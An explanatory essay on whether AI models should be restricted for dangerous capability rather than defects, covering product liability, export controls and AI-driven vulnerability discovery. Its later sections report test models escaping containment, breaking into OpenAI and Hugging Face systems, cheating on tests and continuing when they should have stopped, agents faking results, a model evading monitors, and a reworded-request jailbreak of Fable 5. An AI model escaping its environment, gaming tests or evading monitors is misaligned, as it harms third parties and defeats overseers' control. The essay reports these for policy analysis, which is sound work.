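# Regulating AI Models by Capability Rather Than Defect

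## How AI models are released and how software flaws are found and fixed

Capability-based restriction of an AI model means limiting who may have or use it because of what it can do when it works as intended. Most product regulation deals with products that break or fail their buyers. In 2026, governments and AI developers began to limit models that worked as designed, chiefly those that were unusually good at finding flaws in software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, used one of them, Claude Mythos Preview from the US company Anthropic, to find 271 security flaws that it then fixed in Firefox 150, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*. An attacker who found the same flaws first could have used them against Firefox's users. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5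 and Claude Mythos 5, and lifted them eighteen days later. Such measures raise the question of whether an ability can justify keeping a working model from people, and if so, from whom and how.

### Weights and access

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training on text and code adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and everyone else has to use it through someone who can.

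Most of the strongest models reach the public through their developer's servers. Users send requests through a website or a program, and the developer runs the model on its own or rented computers and returns the answer. Users never receive the weights. Because every request passes through computers the developer controls, it can filter requests, close accounts, change the model or switch it off. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* says providers of closed models "retain full control" over deployment and use. They can use that control quickly. When the June order barred foreign nationals from the two models with immediate effect, Anthropic suspended both for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

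With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The Chinese company Z.ai did this with its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, four days after the US order against Anthropic's models. A business can run an open-weight model on its own machines, keep its data to itself, adapt the model to its own work and avoid depending on a single supplier. Microsoft (2026) argued for open weights on these grounds in an August letter, but conceded that the original developer cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

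The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page, but people keep the copies they have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that users can also bypass the model's built-in protections, for example by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. A few hundred examples of compliance may undo a refusal that the developer trained in, and no company is in a position to block what the model then produces.

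Server access and open weights are the two ends of a range. *Beyond Release* (2025) treats release as a gradient, in which a developer may release some components of a system and withhold others. A developer can also offer one set of weights as several products. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong protections and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer protections, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

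Even when a model runs only on the company's own servers, withdrawing it has limits. Withdrawal stops only future use, so a user who has already obtained a list of software flaws from the model still has the list. It also depends on the developer keeping the weights secret, because a thief who copied them could keep running the model, like someone who had downloaded an open-weight model.

### What an AI agent does with code

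An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. A notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, describes agents as systems built on large AI models that can automate complex tasks on a user's behalf. A program around the model gives it tools, such as the ability to open files and run commands, then feeds the result of each action back to the model, which produces the next action.

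A programmer might ask an agent to find out why an application crashes on certain files and fix it. The agent lists the application's files, searches for the code that handles incoming data, reads it and guesses the cause. It then runs the application on a test file, reads the error message and revises its guess if necessary. Next, it edits a few lines and runs the application's existing tests to check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. If a test fails, the agent repeats the process.

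The ability to run code is important because it lets the agent check its guesses. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, tried Mythos on live code in critical parts of its infrastructure. According to Stokel-Walker, the model could chain several minor bugs and write small demonstration programs to test whether attackers could use them. Skilled human researchers do this too, but a company can run as many copies of an agent as its computing budget allows and assign each one a different part of the code.

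### The life of a software flaw

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could use to make the software do something its owner does not allow, such as handing over other customers' passwords. Most bugs are annoying but do not allow this. NIST's definition also covers weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls, and includes weaknesses that an event could trigger by accident. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, points out that vulnerabilities can arise at any stage from a system's design to its deployment. A well-written program may therefore be vulnerable if it is set up badly.

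An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. For example, a website might ask for a visitor's name and pass whatever the visitor types straight to its database. The missing check is the vulnerability, and the exploit is a "name" that contains a database command. The patch may be a single line that makes the site treat every entry as plain text. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines an exploit as a tool for attacking a system, which is the usual sense, but defenders also write exploits. A harmless demonstration is often the quickest way to convince a maintainer (the person or company responsible for a piece of software) that a reported flaw is real.

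A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about or have not yet fixed. The name refers to the number of days they have had to deal with it. People use the term loosely for either the flaw or the exploit, and CERT/CC avoids the term in its guide to disclosure.

When a flaw is handled well, the process starts with someone finding it, either by testing the software on purpose or, as CERT/CC observes, by being a security-minded user who notices that something looks out of place. The finder then reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, because an early announcement would tell attackers about a flaw that nobody can yet fix. Finders often set a deadline after which they will publish anyway, since a maintainer under no pressure may not act on the report. The maintainer reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is, and writes and tests a patch. The patch and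 a short notice are then usually published together, and everyone who runs the software has to install the patch.

Installing the patch is often the slowest step. In a hypothetical case, a researcher reports a flaw in a program that runs websites on 1 March, and the maintainers publish a patch on 15 April. By the middle of May, half of the affected machines have the patch; a year later, some still lack it. Until 15 April, the flaw is a zero-day and is dangerous mainly if someone else has found it independently. Once the patch is published, attackers can locate the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program to see which lines the maintainers changed. Publishing a patch can therefore immediately increase the danger to machines that have not installed it.

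Red Hat, a company that sells and supports open-source software, uses the term "vulnerability window" for the time between a flaw's publication and the release of a fix or workaround. When the fix is released with the announcement, the term can cover the time it takes to apply the patch. Administrators can have good reasons to delay patching. A patch can break other software, so careful administrators test it first. A hospital cannot restart certain machines whenever it likes, and some devices have no convenient way to receive updates. CERT/CC lists reducing the number of vulnerable installations as quickly as possible among the aims of vulnerability response, and a patch does not reduce that number until it is installed. For example, Mozilla's 271 fixes protected people once they were running the new version of Firefox.

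President Trump's order of 2 June, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), told the US Treasury to form a clearinghouse with other agencies and, on a voluntary basis, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm those found, and set priorities for repairing them and distributing patches. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, since they might otherwise take a long time to install patches.

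### Safeguards, classifiers and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and review past use for signs of misuse. Anthropic uses several of these measures together because any one of them can fail.

A classifier is a smaller AI system that scans the requests sent to a model and the model's answers, and flags or blocks those it classifies as harmful. It misses some dangerous requests and blocks some innocent ones. It is separate from the model's weights, so a person who runs a downloaded model can leave it out.

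A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, while a "universal" jailbreak unlocks a class of behaviours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely immune to jailbreaks.

### Dual use

The term "dual use" comes from export law. After the Second World War the United States began to require licences for exports to the Soviet bloc, and Congress made peacetime controls permanent with the Export Control Act of 1949. That year the Western allies set up an informal body, CoCom, to coordinate their national controls. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains why these controls spread from weapons to ordinary goods. The NATO countries did not expect to match the Warsaw Pact in troops and conventional arms, so they relied on better technology. Much of that technology also had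 commercial uses, so they had to control its sale to preserve their lead.

Dual-use goods were, in the Academies' phrase, "not inherently military in character", though officials went on disputing where the line with munitions lay. Current US export regulations, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* sets out, define a dual-use item as one with civil applications and also applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. (The regulations reach further than the term does, and cover some purely civilian items.)

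The triggered spark gap, for example, is a high-speed electrical switch. Hospitals use it in lithotripters, machines that break up kidney stones, but it can also be used to detonate a nuclear weapon. The switch does the same thing in both, so inspecting it for faults would not reveal which use it was intended for.

The term "dual-use" is now used more loosely in discussions of AI. It describes a capability that serves both legitimate and harmful ends, including ordinary crime with no military connection. The ability to find software vulnerabilities is dual-use because maintainers need it to fix flaws and intruders need it to exploit them.

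### The official bodies

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and interprets export policy for dual-use goods, software and technology. Its *Policy Guidance* also covers "deemed exports", which are transfers of technology to foreign nationals and can take place inside the United States.

The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models and is the industry's main point of contact with the federal government. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump signed an order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*,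 its duties are to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It receives only $10 million a year and had no permanent head in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Department of War (formerly Defense), gathers foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive computer systems. Under Executive Order 14409, its director consults other officials and then decides which AI models are "covered frontier models". These are models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that federal agencies set through a classified testing process.

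The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. It has worked jointly with CAISI, the American centre, and ABC News puts the institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's.

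## The difference between a faulty model and one that is too capable

The government bodies that test AI models measure what a model can do, whereas courts have usually asked what is wrong with a dangerous product. Under product liability law, a person injured by a product can claim compensation from its maker or seller, but normally has to show that the product was defective.

### Defects in product liability law

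In the United States, the usual starting point for defining a defect is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its restatements summarize the law and aren't binding on their own, but many courts adopt them. The 1998 volume on products defines three categories of defect, which CALI's law-school textbook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* quotes in full. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, however much care the maker took. It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks of harm, and the absence of that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. It has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced or avoided such risks, and their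 absence makes the product not reasonably safe.

A truck that leaves the factory with a loose bolt has a manufacturing defect, because the design called for a tight one. If the design called for a bolt too weak for the load when a stronger one was a reasonable option, every truck of that type has a design defect. A sound truck sold without notice of its load limit may have a warning defect.

A dangerous product is not necessarily defective. Tiburicio Ledesma lost control of a nearly new Ford pickup in Austin in 1999, and a jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded him $215,380. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial, in a judgment that CALI reprints. The trial judge had let the jurors treat any "condition" that made the truck unreasonably dangerous as a defect, when they should have decided whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications. The court added that a product's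 failure does not by itself prove a defect. Open Casebook points out that products can injure people even when they work exactly as they should. Its example is a man who drove into a bike shop in a car with no known defect.

The European Union defines defects more broadly. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it falls short of "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or of what the law requires. The Directive has no separate categories of defect. Courts weigh all the circumstances, including the product's design, its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. They judge safety rather than usefulness, so a phone is defective if its battery catches fire, but not merely because it cannot make calls.

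The Directive replaces a 1985 law and makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The Directive does not treat information as a product. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. They cannot claim for property used exclusively for work or for data used for work.

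The revised EU Product Liability Directive covers products marketed after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which Baird (2026), a lawyer, describes as a typing error that the EU has since corrected. Baird reports that by September three member states had written the Directive into national law and twelve more had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, and it takes effect on 9 December. Nicolas (2026) notes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that German courts will still have to work out when a software fault gives someone a claim. Models already on the market stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update can bring a product under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). This may matter more for AI than for products that change less often, since developers update their models frequently.

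### Harm from a model that succeeds

A defect in an AI model is a failure of the model or its safeguards to do what the developer designed them to do, or what people could reasonably expect. This definition is somewhat wider than the legal ones because it includes failures that endanger nobody. A capability hazard is a harm that becomes possible because the model succeeds. For example, a model that overlooks a flaw in a bank's software has failed, but if it finds the flaw for a thief, its success harms the bank.

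One way to tell a faulty model from one that is too capable is to imagine that it did its task perfectly. The problem is a defect if the danger would shrink and a capability hazard if it would grow. For example, a model that gives bad directions gets safer as it improves, while a model that helps a burglar choose houses gets more dangerous.

The test works only if "the task" means the task the user set, including any limits the user placed on it. If the task were instead defined as "help honest people and nobody else", a model that did it perfectly would never help a criminal, so every capability hazard would count as a defect. Whether the developer should have stopped the user is a separate question about safeguards.

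The danger also depends on who uses the model. A model that is better at finding flaws makes Firefox safer when Mozilla uses it and less safe when an attacker does. A rule about who may use the model can therefore reduce the danger without changing the model itself.

A third difficulty is that danger need not rise or fall steadily with skill. Clumsy attack code might crash a hospital's computers by accident, while flawless code might copy the patient records unnoticed, and it is hard to say which is worse. The test shows whether a perfect model would be more or less dangerous than an ordinary one, but it helps little in judging how great the danger is or how it changes in between.

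In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review in 2025, legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued that regulators should concentrate on abilities that create new threats, such as helping amateurs design pathogens, and leave "boring AI" to existing law. Frazier's distinction between new and familiar dangers does not always match the one between capability hazards and defects, because a capability hazard can be too familiar to justify restricting the model. Convincing fake videos are a capability hazard by the test above, since a better model makes a more convincing fake, but Frazier treats them as a familiar problem that existing rules can mostly handle.

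Older technologies can also do harm without being defective. Strong encryption hides a criminal's messages as well as a bank's, and in the 1990s the United States controlled its export as a munition. A properly made opioid tablet relieves pain but can also kill, so governments inspect the factory and also require a prescription. Lock picks work for both locksmiths and burglars, and in many US states carrying them is a crime only if the person intends to break in.

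### Why the remedies differ

The usual remedies for a defect are repair, recall and compensation. None of them fits a capability hazard well.

A model can be repaired only if something in it is broken. After the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, the security specialist Katie Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behaviour in question "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because any attempt would make the model worse at repairing software. Whether the report behind that order showed a defect is disputed. A developer can train a model to be less capable, but doing so removes the ability for every user, including those who need it for defence.

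Recall has a similar problem. A car maker recalls a car to repair a defect, which a model that worked as intended doesn't have. Withdrawing the model would only restrict access to it, and it is too late to do that for an open-weight model because its weights are already public.

Compensation rules can apply to harm from a model that is too capable, but only awkwardly. The attacker does the harm, and the victim may never identify them. Victims of cyberattacks are also often companies, which cannot claim under the European Directive. Still, a developer that expects to pay for other people's attacks has a reason to choose its customers more carefully. Several US senators made roughly this argument in a bipartisan push to hold both the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable, as reported in Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

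Limiting access deals with the hazard more directly, since it keeps the ability away from some people and leaves it intact for others. It can also reduce the harm from a defect. A medical model that makes frequent errors is safer if only pharmacists can use it, because a pharmacist would probably notice a wrong dose that a parent would miss. But limiting access would not be a satisfactory answer if the developer could correct the doses.

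### Applying the test to harder cases

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a login page, and the model writes one that an intruder can get past. This is a defect, because a perfect model would have written a secure page. As in hacking cases, the danger comes from an attacker, but here the attacker exploits the model's mistake rather than its skill. If a company sells an application containing that page, the European Union's Directive allows a court to find the application defective because of its vulnerability, and the intruder's part in the harm does not reduce the company's liability. A claim against the model's developer is less certain. The model is a product, but the Directive excludes "the mere source code of software" as information, and a court may have to decide whether that exclusion covers code that a model writes.

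A model that invents a wrong drug dose is also defective under the test, because an accurate answer would remove the danger. In a similar lawsuit, a Florida pastor alleges that OpenAI's ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice and led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

However, the American categories fit such a case poorly. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so no single copy is faulty like the truck with the loose bolt, and no blueprint lists the correct dose. An injured user would probably do better to claim a design defect and argue that the developer could reasonably have trained or filtered the model differently.

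Suppose a stranger gives a model the code of a program that runs websites, and the model finds three real flaws in it. The model is working correctly, and a better one would find more. Whether anyone is harmed depends on whether the stranger reports the flaws or exploits them, which nobody can determine by inspecting the model's answer. This is the clearest capability hazard of the five cases and the one that access rules suit best.

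In the fourth case, the model works but its safeguard fails. Suppose a developer puts a classifier in front of a flaw-finding model to block attackers' requests, and one gets through. The result of the test depends on which part it is applied to. The classifier has a defect, because a perfect one would have blocked the request, while the model is a capability hazard, because a perfect one would have given the attacker even more help. The classifier is comparable to a smoke alarm under European law. When a court assesses a product that exists to prevent damage, it takes into account the product's failure to do so.

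Not every jailbreak proves a defect. If no developer can make a model completely immune to jailbreaks, as Anthropic believes, people can reasonably expect only that the safeguard will stop most attempts and that the developer will respond when one succeeds. How many attempts the safeguard has to stop depends on what the model can do, which makes this case harder than the smoke alarm.

### When a capable model exceeds its authority

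The fifth case is a capable model that does something nobody authorised. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before the release of its GPT-6 Astra model, distinguishes two ways the model can cause serious cyber harm. Malicious people can use it to attack others, or it can take harmful actions that neither its users nor its developer approved. OpenAI wants safeguards against both, and notes that the second risk also exists during development, before the model has any customers.

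In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person told them to do this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver was a highly capable research model that the company had not intended to release. The models were largely trying to cheat on their tests, and some kept going when they should have stopped. Much of the activity involved 198 of the 898 test tasks, which no OpenAI model had ever solved.

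OpenAI had asked the models to solve exercises inside a closed environment. Models performing perfectly would have solved what they could, reported the rest as unsolved and stayed inside. That would have been less dangerous, so the models' behaviour was a defect. This defect led them to attack another company, but they succeeded because of their capability. A weaker model with the same tendency to cheat would probably have failed to get out, or to get far if it did.

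OpenAI is responding by both repairing its models and containing them. It is training them to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. It is also isolating its test environments more strictly, restricting internet access and tightening control over model weights, which would help even if the training failed. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

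Later tests suggest that the defect can shrink while the capability grows. OpenAI built a simulation around the hardest tasks from the July tests, with tempting targets placed nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to get into those targets in 56% of runs when OpenAI removed its normal safeguards, while Astra never tried. Yet Astra is much better at finding and exploiting flaws, and it is the first model OpenAI has placed in its highest category of cyber risk. If the results hold outside the simulation, Astra is less likely than Sol to attack someone unprompted but more useful to a person who wants to carry out an attack.

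They may not hold completely. OpenAI designed the simulation itself, after an incident it wanted not to repeat. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra has more control over its visible reasoning than Sol and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI found Astra less likely to break safety rules overall, but these abilities could make a defect harder to observe and therefore harder to rule out.

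Product liability law would be hard to apply to the July incident, whether the model was called faulty or too capable. The European Directive applies to products put on the EU market or into service there, but this was an unreleased research model, and the direct victim was a company. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing argument over who should be responsible for harm during testing. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, and Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament now want to revive such rules. Their centre-right colleague Arba Kokalari replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

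According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. This would be an unusual combination of the two approaches, because a model's capability would decide which companies the rules cover, while the remedy would be liability, which the law normally uses for defects.

### Is a missing safeguard a design defect?

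In the same parliamentary debate, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The charger explodes because it is faulty, so the comparison fits a model that invents drug doses better than one that successfully finds security flaws for a thief.

A lawyer could answer that the model failed too, but at a different point. Suppose a developer sells a model that will find flaws for anyone who asks. The developer could foresee that criminals would ask, and it could have added identity checks or a filter at reasonable cost. Under the American definition, leaving out a reasonable alternative that would have reduced a foreseeable risk can be a design defect. If so, "too capable" is only another name for "badly designed", and courts could handle such a model as they handle a power saw without a blade guard, with no need for a separate kind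 of regulation.

This objection is serious, and people are already bringing similar claims. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a suit over what its headline calls a "safeguard shortfall". The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a personalised plan for murdering him. If that is true, encouraging her delusions was a failure that more accurate answers would have made less dangerous, but a model better at planning would have made the murder plan more dangerous. The suit attributes both dangers to the company's alleged choice to put engagement before safety.

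OpenAI has also contested liability for a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Such cases will affect how far American courts treat a misused model as defective.

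European claimants may face a further obstacle. The European Union's Directive counts some misuse as foreseeable use, but its examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children. Elsewhere it refers to use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and a planned cyberattack is unlawful even if it is predictable.

Even if the courts accept the objection, they cannot apply it without considering capability, because whether a safeguard is adequate depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that cannot find flaws in software needs no filter for requests to find them, and a court would not call it defective for lacking one. If the same chatbot gained Astra's skills, the missing filter would become a serious omission. Likewise, a saw needs a blade guard because it cuts well. A judge therefore has to find out how dangerous the model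 would be without the safeguard before deciding whether the design was reasonable.

The distinction between a faulty model and one that is too capable is not perfectly clean. A capable model with poor safeguards can be a capability hazard and have a design defect at the same time, and a victim may reasonably sue over the defect. The distinction still separates the risk a developer can fix from the risk it can only control. If a better filter would reduce the risk enough, the developer can improve the filter and keep selling the model to everyone. If no available filter would, the design-defect argument fails because there is no reasonable alternative design, and the remaining choice is to limit who gets the model or accept the risk. This happens sooner with open-weight models, since users can remove whatever safeguards the developer adds.

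OpenAI used both approaches with Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI planned to offer the most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers, and later to more defenders through a separate access programme. It also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate security work.

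## Why repairing code and finding vulnerabilities draw on the same ability

Safeguards like Astra's interrupt legitimate security work because defenders and attackers want many of the same things from a model. Nobody can deliberately repair a flaw without first finding it. But an attack usually also takes several skills that a maintainer often doesn't need. If developers could separate those skills from repair, they could restrict them with little effect on repair work.

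### A repair, step by step

The function below records a user's name without checking its length, which is a textbook flaw. It is written in C, an old language that much of the world's software still uses.

```c
struct user {
    char name[16];
    int  visits;
};

int set_name(struct user *u, const char *input) {
    strcpy(u->name, input);
    return 0;
}
```

The top part sets aside sixteen places in memory for the name, followed directly by a count of the user's visits. The function `set_name` takes whatever the user typed and copies it into the name, then returns 0 to report success.

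Repairing the function starts with reading the code to find where its input comes from. The function is safe in practice if another part of the program already cuts every name to ten characters, but not if the name arrives straight from a web form. An attacker who reads the same code learns which parts of the program accept data from strangers, and therefore where to look for vulnerabilities.

Next, the maintainer locates the fault, in the line with `strcpy`. That function copies characters until the input ends, without checking whether they fit. C also stores a zero after each piece of text to mark its end, so sixteen places hold only fifteen characters. A longer name spills into the memory that holds the visit count. Knowing where the fault is helps an attacker as much as the maintainer, and in a program with millions of lines it may be the hardest thing to find out.

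The maintainer then has to explain why the fault matters. A wrong visit count is a nuisance, but if the neighbouring memory recorded whether the user was an administrator, an overlong name might change what the user could do. Maintainers need this explanation to decide which of fifty reports to deal with today, and an attacker can use it to decide which of the fifty flaws are worth pursuing.

Now the maintainer can change the code:

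```c
int set_name(struct user *u, const char *input) {
    if (strlen(input) >= 16)
        return -1;
    strcpy(u->name, input);
    return 0;
}
```

The two new lines check the input's length and return -1 to report failure if it is too long. The check has to reject names of sixteen or more characters. If it rejected only names longer than sixteen, a name of exactly sixteen characters would still overflow by one place, even though the code would look fixed.

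A patch points to the flaw it fixes, so an attacker can find vulnerabilities without asking for them, by having a model repair a file and reading the changes. Moussouris, who had read the research behind the June export controls, wrote for Luta Security that Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but complied when researchers asked it to "fix this code".

The last step is a test that fails before the change and passes after it:

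```c
void test_name_length(void) {
    struct user u = {0};
    assert(set_name(&u, "sixteen letters!") == -1);
    assert(set_name(&u, "fifteen letters") == 0);
}
```

The first check calls the function with a sixteen-character name and passes only if the function rejects it. It fails on the old function, which accepts the name, and passes on the repaired one, which returns -1. The second check confirms that the function still accepts the longest name that fits, because a function that rejected every name would be secure but useless.

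The test gives an attacker an input that reaches the flaw. This input does little damage, because the program writes only a single zero past the end of the name, but it confirms that the flaw is real. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the company normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

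Real flaws can be nearly as simple. AI models helped Mozilla find one in Firefox. If a table on a web page had more than 65,535 rows, a number became too large for the space the browser had set aside for it. Years of fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program huge numbers of random or distorted inputs, had missed the flaw.

### From a flaw to an attack

After repairing a flaw, a maintainer knows where it was, why it mattered and what input triggered it. An attacker usually needs more than this knowledge to break into a computer.

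A suspected flaw is of little use until someone shows that it can be triggered. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) calls a suspicion without a working proof "speculation". Models produce plenty of it, because when asked to find bugs they report some whether or not the code has any. A triggering input proves that the program misbehaves, but often it only crashes the program. A crash may be enough for a saboteur, but a thief has to make the program do something chosen in advance, and do it reliably on other people's machines, where the operating system may shuffle the layout of memory so that attackers can't predict where anything is.

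Mozilla explains that a single high-severity bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox. The browser runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes over that process still needs another flaw to escape it, and perhaps a third to get past the operating system, so attackers chain exploits together. In one test, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could write a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system.

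OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel shows roughly how many flaws remain after each stage. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs most of the world's servers, and it controls what every other program on the machine may do. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes an automated system that finds flaws in the kernel, builds exploits for them and writes patches. The flaws of most interest were local privilege escalations, which let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it.

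According to *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a report by the Russian technology news site OpenNET, AI agents first picked out the 2.8 million lines of Linux kernel code most likely to contain flaws, about 7% of the total. They searched those lines for possible flaws, then wrote trial exploits and ran them in isolated virtual machines to rule out false positives. Finally, they developed the trials into full exploits that could get past the defences enabled on an ordinary Linux system.

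The system identified 1,724 vulnerabilities. It built exploits that gained full control from 948 of them, or 55%, and exploits that leaked information from another 291. OpenAI then tried exploits in the much stricter environment that Google uses for a hacking competition called kernelCTF, and only 21 of those for privilege escalation worked. Much of that drop may be because the environment exposes fewer parts of the kernel to attack. Twenty-one is still a lot for this competition, where all human and machine entrants together had demonstrated 26 such exploits in 2026.

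Each of the 948 exploits requires the attacker to already have an account on the computer, so they would be most useful as the second half of a chain, after another exploit has provided access. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the whole run cost $1.2 million in computing at OpenAI's prices, or roughly $1,280 per exploit. OpenNET compares this with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests pay for a similar exploit. The comparison probably favors OpenAI's system too much, since a contest pays for an exploit against a target it has chosen, while the system could use whichever flaws it managed to exploit.

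Accounts differ on which models produced the exploits. OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber, while Axios, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), credits the newer GPT-6 Cyber. Either way, the number rose quickly. In June, The Hacker News (2026) had reported only 24 privilege-escalation exploits for the Linux kernel from OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak. Better models and a bigger search could each have contributed to the increase, and the two totals alone aren't enough to tell how much.

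Some stages also require a more capable model than others. When Cloudflare ran other leading models through the same system it used for Mythos Preview, they found a fair number of the same bugs and sometimes reasoned about them better than the company expected. But they would describe an interesting bug and explain why it mattered, then stop before finding out whether an attacker could use it. Mythos Preview went on to chain the bugs together. The other models already did much of what a maintainer needs for a repair, but they left out the part that is valuable to an attacker.

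### What defenders found in their own code

Mozilla had already tried reviewing code with models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. Results improved once the models could run code. In early 2026, Anthropic's researchers sent Mozilla more than a dozen confirmed security issues, each with a test case that reproduced the problem, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026). The early search used Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly 6,000 C++ files. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, it led to 112 reports, of which 22 described security flaws, 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla fixed the 22 flaws in Firefox 148.

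Mozilla then built its own harness, the program around an agent's model. The harness ran many copies of the model at once, each on a separate virtual machine and looking for bugs in one file. In the basic prompt, Mozilla told the model that a certain piece of code contained a bug and asked it to find the bug and build a test case. These are the steps of a repair that come before the fix. Mozilla's engineers wrote and reviewed the patches, and more than a hundred people contributed code.

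The search, using an early version of Mythos Preview, found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Another 80 were moderate because they needed unusual steps from the victim, and 11 were low. Across all its releases and methods, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with a typical 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

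Mozilla attributes the rise from 22 to 271 both to more capable models and to its engineers becoming much better at steering them and filtering their output. It did not run a controlled comparison, so the twelvefold increase does not measure the model's improvement alone. Opus 4.6 also found further flaws once Mozilla put it in the new harness, so 22 understates what that model could do.

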